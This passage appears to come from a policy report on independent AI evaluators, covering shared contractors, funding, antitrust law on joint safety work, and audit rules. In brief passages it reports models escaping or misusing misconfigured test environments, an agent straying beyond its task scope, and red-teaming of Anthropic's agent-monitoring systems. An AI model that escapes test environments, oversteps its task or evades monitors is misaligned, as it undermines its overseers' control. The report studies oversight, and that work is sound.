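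### One contractor, several developers

Competing developers often hire the same specialist, and its mistakes then affect all of them. ITPro identified Irregular as the source of misconfigurations that led to incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had listed Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, among the outside testers for o3 in its 2025 reply to the Future of Life Institute.

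When developers share a contractor, testing problems become rarer but much more widespread. Suppose any contractor has a 5 per cent chance of setting up its tests wrongly in a given year, and that a wrong set-up affects every client. If six developers each use a different contractor, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one developer has a problem, but practically no chance that all six do. If they share one contractor, there is a 5 per cent chance that all six have a problem at once. The expected number of affected developers is 0.3 in both cases, but sharing is worse if several simultaneous accidents would overwhelm the people who have to contain them.

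The contractor is only partly at fault in such cases, because a gap in a test environment does no harm unless the model goes through it. After incidents with its models in the summer of 2026, Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two problems with the models themselves. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes these problems as motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic says it has since developed practices for third-party evaluators.

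Evaluators are also targets. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models through METR's account, and others later probed its public systems, according to METR (2026). METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator embedded in several developers could hold secrets from all of them, so a thief might gain more by breaking in there than at any single developer. METR separates its Anthropic team from other staff, which should limit the damage somewhat. Separately, an initial scan of METR's own tests found no evidence that any agent had attacked third parties.

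A consortium that ran its members' tests would concentrate the risk in the same way. Its members would at least have a right to hear about a fault together, whereas a commercial contractor may be reluctant to tell one client about a mistake it made for another. Developers could fix much of this by requiring in every contract that the contractor warn all its clients of a serious fault within a day or two.

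### Paying evaluators without making them dependent

Brundage and colleagues call for urgently exploring alternatives to having the audited company pay for its own audit. Donors, a pooled fund, insurers or governments could pay instead, though evaluators would then depend to some degree on whoever pays.

Because donations fund METR, it can publish an unwelcome finding without losing a fee. But donations can also reduce its credibility with people who distrust the donors or their causes. Curi reports that critics have attacked some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to effective altruism, a charitable movement in which many people consider advanced AI a grave danger. A donor whose fortune consisted of shares in an AI developer would be a worse problem, because the donation would indirectly recreate the conflict of interest. Donors can also lose interest, as the oil companies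 did after the Exxon Valdez spill.

A pooled fund makes an evaluator less dependent on any one developer. Suppose an evaluator spends $12 million a year and a single client provides half of it. A harsh report could cost it $6 million. If six developers each paid $2 million into a fund instead, one developer could take away at most $2 million by leaving, and nothing if contributions were compulsory. But if the six also elected the fund's board, they could together cut off the whole $12 million. The fund would therefore need trustees from outside the industry and multi-year grants. It could also assign evaluators at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, so that no developer could steer money towards a lenient evaluator.

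Insurers have a financial reason to want strict evaluations, because they pay when a careless developer has an accident. But that reason applies only to losses up to the policy limit. If a policy covers losses up to $500 million, the insurer pays the same for an accident that does $600 million of damage as for one that does $20 billion. Some insurers don't want to cover AI at all and have asked governments to let them exclude it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject those requests quickly.

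With public funding, evaluators would depend on politics instead of developers and donors. The United States showed little sign of offering such funding in September 2026, when a White House official told Axios that the companies had the most expertise and needed to reach a consensus among themselves. Governments could also require audits of the AI systems they buy, especially in health and defence, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. This would give developers a reason to hire auditors that the government trusts.

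Developers can safely fund some evaluation work themselves. In July 2024 Anthropic launched a programme to pay outside organisations to build new evaluations because demand for them exceeded supply, according to *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks*. Such a grant pays for a test rather than a verdict on the developer's own model, so the recipient has less reason to favour the developer. However, the developer still chooses which tests to fund and could avoid those it expects its models to fail.

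None of these schemes would stop a developer from punishing an evaluator by ending its access. METR already has enough money to criticize developers bluntly, but it would have little to assess at Anthropic or OpenAI if they asked it to leave. A guaranteed right of access might therefore do more for its independence than another $71 million in funding.

### What developers have changed so far

The clearest effect of outside evaluation is that developers fix some of the weaknesses it finds. In March 2026 a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has since patched some of them, according to a summary by 4o4-ai. A similar exercise at OpenAI, which METR described in October, also found new weaknesses. In 2025 OpenAI did some follow-up on METR's recommendations about its safety experiments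 for gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. These cases are modest, but they are direct evidence that outsiders found problems a developer's own staff had missed.

There is much less evidence that outsiders affect the decisions that cost developers the most. No public record shows that an evaluator's finding stopped a major release. ITPro reported that OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks, but OpenAI's own tests seem to have revealed the problem. An evaluator may have influenced a release privately, but under the terms that applied until recently, nobody outside would have known.

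Boise State Public Radio also credits evaluators with raising awareness of the technology's risks, and notes that a recent report on how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development has prompted concern in the field. Public concern probably explains the improved terms of October and November better than any single evaluation's findings do, since both companies made their promises after the Hugging Face breach.

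Outsiders cannot tell whether developers now spend more on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic provide office space, computing and staff time to the assessors they host, but neither has published how much. Donations make spending even harder to judge, because they may fund tests that a developer would otherwise have paid for.

Embedded evaluators are better placed than anyone else to find out. They could ask each host at the start how many people and what share of its computing it devotes to safety, ask again a year later, and publish the change even if the host keeps the totals secret. They could also return six months after each exercise and report how many of the weaknesses they found were still unfixed.

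## The law: competition rules and audit requirements

A developer can hire an outside evaluator without consulting its rivals, but developers that set up a joint body are making an agreement with competitors, so they have to consider antitrust law. Other laws can require developers to use an assessor, and how those laws define independence determines whether a body owned by developers could qualify.

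### What rivals may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without examining their effects or the reasons for them. Courts judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight concludes in *AI Pacing Agreements* that the choice between these two methods would decide a case about an agreement to slow AI development.

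If three developers designed a joint test for dangerous biological knowledge, a court would probably ask whether the test saves money, gives customers better information or keeps out competitors. If they instead agreed not to release any new models before June, the court might rule the agreement illegal without examining its effects.

Safety is not a reliable defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead (2026) suggests in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders.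 He still thinks a developer's lawyers could have good reason to advise against a joint pause.

Shared tests are easier to defend. The engineers' ban prevented customers from comparing bids, but a published test could help a hospital compare the safety of two AI models. Developers could therefore argue that the test improves competition.

### From shared warnings to agreed slowdowns

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes technical warnings, which resemble shared information about cybersecurity threats, from discussions of capabilities, investment, release dates and the pace of development. The table applies that distinction to four joint activities.

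| Joint activity | Likely antitrust risk | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing vulnerabilities and incident reports | Low | Including prices, customers, costs or product plans |
| Designing common tests | Fairly low | Denying competitors access to the tests |
| Setting common release thresholds | Substantial | Letting competitors decide whether a model may go on sale |
| Agreeing to slow development | High | Binding limits on what each company builds or releases |

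An incident report can accidentally reveal commercially sensitive information. A developer might warn its rivals that a model due for release in March has learned to escape a certain kind of test environment. The rivals need to know about the escape but not the release date. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers "capabilities of concern", which are harder to separate from product plans than a list of jailbreaks is.

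Rivals can also test one another's products without deciding release dates. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to probe each other's commercially available models, under which neither would keep the other's data. Testing only products already on sale reduces how much sensitive information the companies exchange.

A common release threshold affects competition more directly. Suppose developers agree to hold back any model that succeeds at more than 50 per cent of the cyberattacks in a test until it passes further checks. A model that scores 55 per cent must wait while a competitor's model that scores 45 per cent goes on sale. That may be sensible for safety, but the companies have jointly kept a product off the market. The legal risk is lower if each developer publishes its score and decides for itself when to release its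 model.

Felstead compares three versions of a pause scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models.

If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal agreement among developers to pause could be illegal *per se*. An intermediate option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible than a formal agreement, although one company's failed test would still delay another company's product.

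An outside auditor therefore reduces the antitrust problem but doesn't remove it. Notification, verification and penalties would make a joint pause more effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the developers had an agreement. Embedded evaluators avoid this problem as long as each developer acts on the findings independently.

### Standards that shut out competitors

In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, a private body whose electrical code many states and cities adopt as law, was considering whether to allow plastic conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring in buildings. To keep out a competitor to steel conduit, steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. They won by 394 votes to 390 without breaking the association's rules. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to protect this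 as political lobbying and upheld liability against the country's largest maker of steel conduit.

The standards body can also be liable. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive of a leading maker of boiler safety devices helped run a committee that interpreted the society's safety code. He and the committee's chairman arranged an official-looking letter that cast doubt on a competitor's device, and the company's sales staff used it against the competitor. The Supreme Court held the society liable even though it had not approved the scheme.

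An AI standards authority would face similar risks if its owners wrote a rule that their own models could pass but downloadable models couldn't. Voting seats for outsiders, published reasons and an appeals process would help it show that a rule served safety, but only if the owners couldn't outvote everyone else as the steel companies did.

Joint bodies can harm safety too, by giving their members a way to agree not to compete on it. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, though they had the technology to do so.

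These cases fit Tsoy's model, in which companies spend less on safety training when they coordinate. Antitrust law can therefore protect safety investment as well as discourage cooperation, and it gives an AI consortium a legal reason to set minimum levels of testing but no maximum.

### The dispute over a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He thought the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic,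 Google on AI Safety* (2026).

The two companies may disagree less than they appear to. Lehane was talking about safety work already under way. Amodei's plan also included possible joint limits on training runs, computing power and the use of AI to improve AI. Those limits would be much harder to defend under existing law.

Andrew Ferguson opposed an exemption. He chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. Ferguson said that asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies were trying to protect themselves from new competitors. He said this was his personal opinion.

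The Justice Department was more open to discussion but also doubted that AI companies needed an exemption. Stanley Woodward, the head of its antitrust section, was considering updating the government's guidance on cybersecurity cooperation, according to Nylen's *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (2026). He said on 17 September that any leading developer with a concern could have a meeting, but that none had asked for one. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Such an exemption would go well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

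Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine cooperation on safety needs no antitrust exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Most of the unnamed experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted clearer guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One expert warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

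Smaller developers worry about who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of commercially aligned companies writing them "behind an antitrust waiver". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar concerns among lawmakers and regulators. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article written before Amodei asked for the waiver, argues that his safety proposals would restrict open models. It compares the proposals to drug companies designing an approval process that makers of generic drugs can't afford.

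Cohere competes with the companies that would benefit from a waiver, so Gomez has an interest in opposing it, just as Anthropic has an interest in the rules it proposes. But the steel companies in *Allied Tube* show why the concern is reasonable. A waiver could partly address that concern if it covered only technical warnings, required participating companies to share them with smaller developers and expired after a few years.

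### Protections that already exist

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research partial protection from antitrust liability. Courts must judge a qualifying project under the rule of reason. Someone who proves a $10 million loss in an antitrust case can normally collect triple that, $30 million, but if the companies notified the government of their project in time, the damages are $10 million plus interest and legal costs. The Act could help developers build a joint test suite, but Holland & Knight considers its protection incomplete for agreements to slow development.

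A 2004 amendment extended similar protection to standards organisations that use open and balanced procedures, but not to the companies taking part. An AI standards authority controlled by three developers would probably have to give outsiders a real say to qualify, and its owners could still face triple damages.

Cybersecurity exchanges have two further sources of protection. In 2014 the Justice Department and FTC said in a policy statement that properly designed sharing of technical cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement doesn't bind courts or prevent private lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts qualifying exchanges between companies from antitrust liability.

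However, Congress let the 2015 Act lapse on 30 September 2025, revived it that November and then extended it for short periods, including one that ended on 30 September 2026. Companies can rely on it after that date only if Congress has renewed it again. The Act also covers cyber threats rather than AI dangers in general. A warning that attackers are using a certain jailbreak to steal data might qualify, but a warning that a model helps people design a biological virus probably wouldn't.

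A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would fill some of this gap by letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy their models. According to Claims Journal, Congress had added it to the annual defence bill by September. This permission would be much narrower than permission to agree on a slowdown, but it might be enough for an incident exchange.

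Companies have less guidance on other kinds of cooperation than they did a few years ago. Federal guidelines issued in 2000 created a safety zone for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of each affected market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The government withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and began consulting on new ones in February 2026. It had not issued a replacement by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Restoring the old safety zone would probably not help the leading AI developers, whose combined share of the market for advanced models is likely well above 20 per cent.

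State attorneys general can bring their own antitrust cases, so new federal guidance would not settle the matter either. Attorneys general from 11 states and the District of Columbia oppose exceptions for particular industries and want courts to examine each collaboration on its facts, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. A developer could therefore have the Justice Department's approval for a joint project and still have to defend it in court.

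### State rules for audits and auditors

Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits of large developers of advanced models. Whether a developer consortium could supply the auditor under such a law depends on how strictly the law defines independence. If an auditor only has to be a separate organisation, a testing company owned by six developers could argue that it is separate from each of them. If the law bans financial or management ties to the audited company, the testing company would almost certainly be excluded.

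The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 proposed voluntary certification for AI developers. The state attorney general would approve private bodies to certify them, and certified developers would gain some protection against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The attorney general would consider each body's independence from the AI industry, so a developer consortium would have little chance of approval. But developers could choose among the approved bodies, and the legal protection would give them more reason to pick a lenient one.

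AB 1405, introduced in California in the same year, would regulate AI auditors but wouldn't require developers to have audits. Starting in January 2027, auditors would have to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits. The bill would also give the public a way to report misconduct. Enrolment would make auditors easier to identify, but it wouldn't establish that they were competent. Nor would enrolment alone exclude auditors owned by developers, so the rules on conflicts of interest would have to do that.

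California may change its approach again. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a group of experts to recommend, within two months, ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, Fladgate reports. In the same order, he sought to speed up independent oversight of AI companies.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal has become more specific about who selects the assessor. A discussion draft released in June 2026 would have required audits of the largest developers twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, kept outside review and assigned it to "independent verification organizations" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

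Representative Lori Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the outline would apply to developers of the most powerful models that had spent at least $5 billion on AI development, including spending by affiliates, in the previous 36 months. That is an average of about $1.67 billion a year. The high threshold partly addresses the fear that safety rules would burden smaller competitors.

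Assessors would work on site, with access to internal models and staff, and judge the developer's controls for each category of catastrophic risk. Developers would at first choose their own assessors, subject to independence standards. Once enough licensed assessors were available for a category, the Commerce Department would assign them. The department might therefore assign a developer's assessor for cyberattacks while the developer still chose its own for biological weapons.

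Assigning auditors to firms, instead of letting firms choose them, was part of the package of reforms that made auditors more accurate in Gujarat. A body owned by the developers would probably fail any serious independence standard, and assigning it to audit one of its owners would defeat the purpose of taking the choice away from developers.

Under the outline, Commerce could also order a developer to act, after notice and a hearing, if an assessor found a serious weakness and the developer's response fell short. Responsible Care's auditors had no such authority behind them. An order from Commerce would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys the government isn't making an agreement with its competitors. Felstead makes the same point about a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds.

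At the end of 2026, the proposal was still far from becoming law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted her changes. According to Trahan's office, the July bill would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Her November outline would instead generally let states enforce laws at least as protective as the federal one, so Illinois could keep a stricter audit requirement.

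### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Meta declined to sign, but it still has to obey the Act.

The code's safety chapter asks signatories to test their models themselves and to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test them too. There are two main exceptions. A developer doesn't need an outside evaluator if it can show that its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. Because of the second exception, a shortage of evaluators weakens the requirement.

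Developers choose their own evaluators under the code, which creates no common fund to pay them. A consortium's testing body would have difficulty proving that it was independent of a developer that part-owned it. It could still design tests for independent evaluators to use, or collect money to pay them, provided its owners had no control over the results.

### The White House accord

The White House accord is voluntary, but its first deadlines come sooner than those of most of the laws. The Standard reports that administration officials and six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) met on 3 December 2026 and set dates for carrying it out. The external auditors should be in place by 31 December, along with an internal team at each company and a process for monitoring its models' alignment and preventing them from entering other systems in unexpected ways. The minimum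 control standards are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each company's board should meet by then to review compliance.

Companies that committed to hiring an external auditor can choose their own. The White House's announcement of the dates set no test of independence and no rule on payment, so it did not clearly exclude a body owned by several developers, which would be external to any one company but still belong to the industry. Companies are unlikely to use such a body in the first round, because the planned standards authority isn't ready to audit anyone. With four weeks between the meeting and the deadline, most signatories would find it quickest to hire an assessor they already knew.
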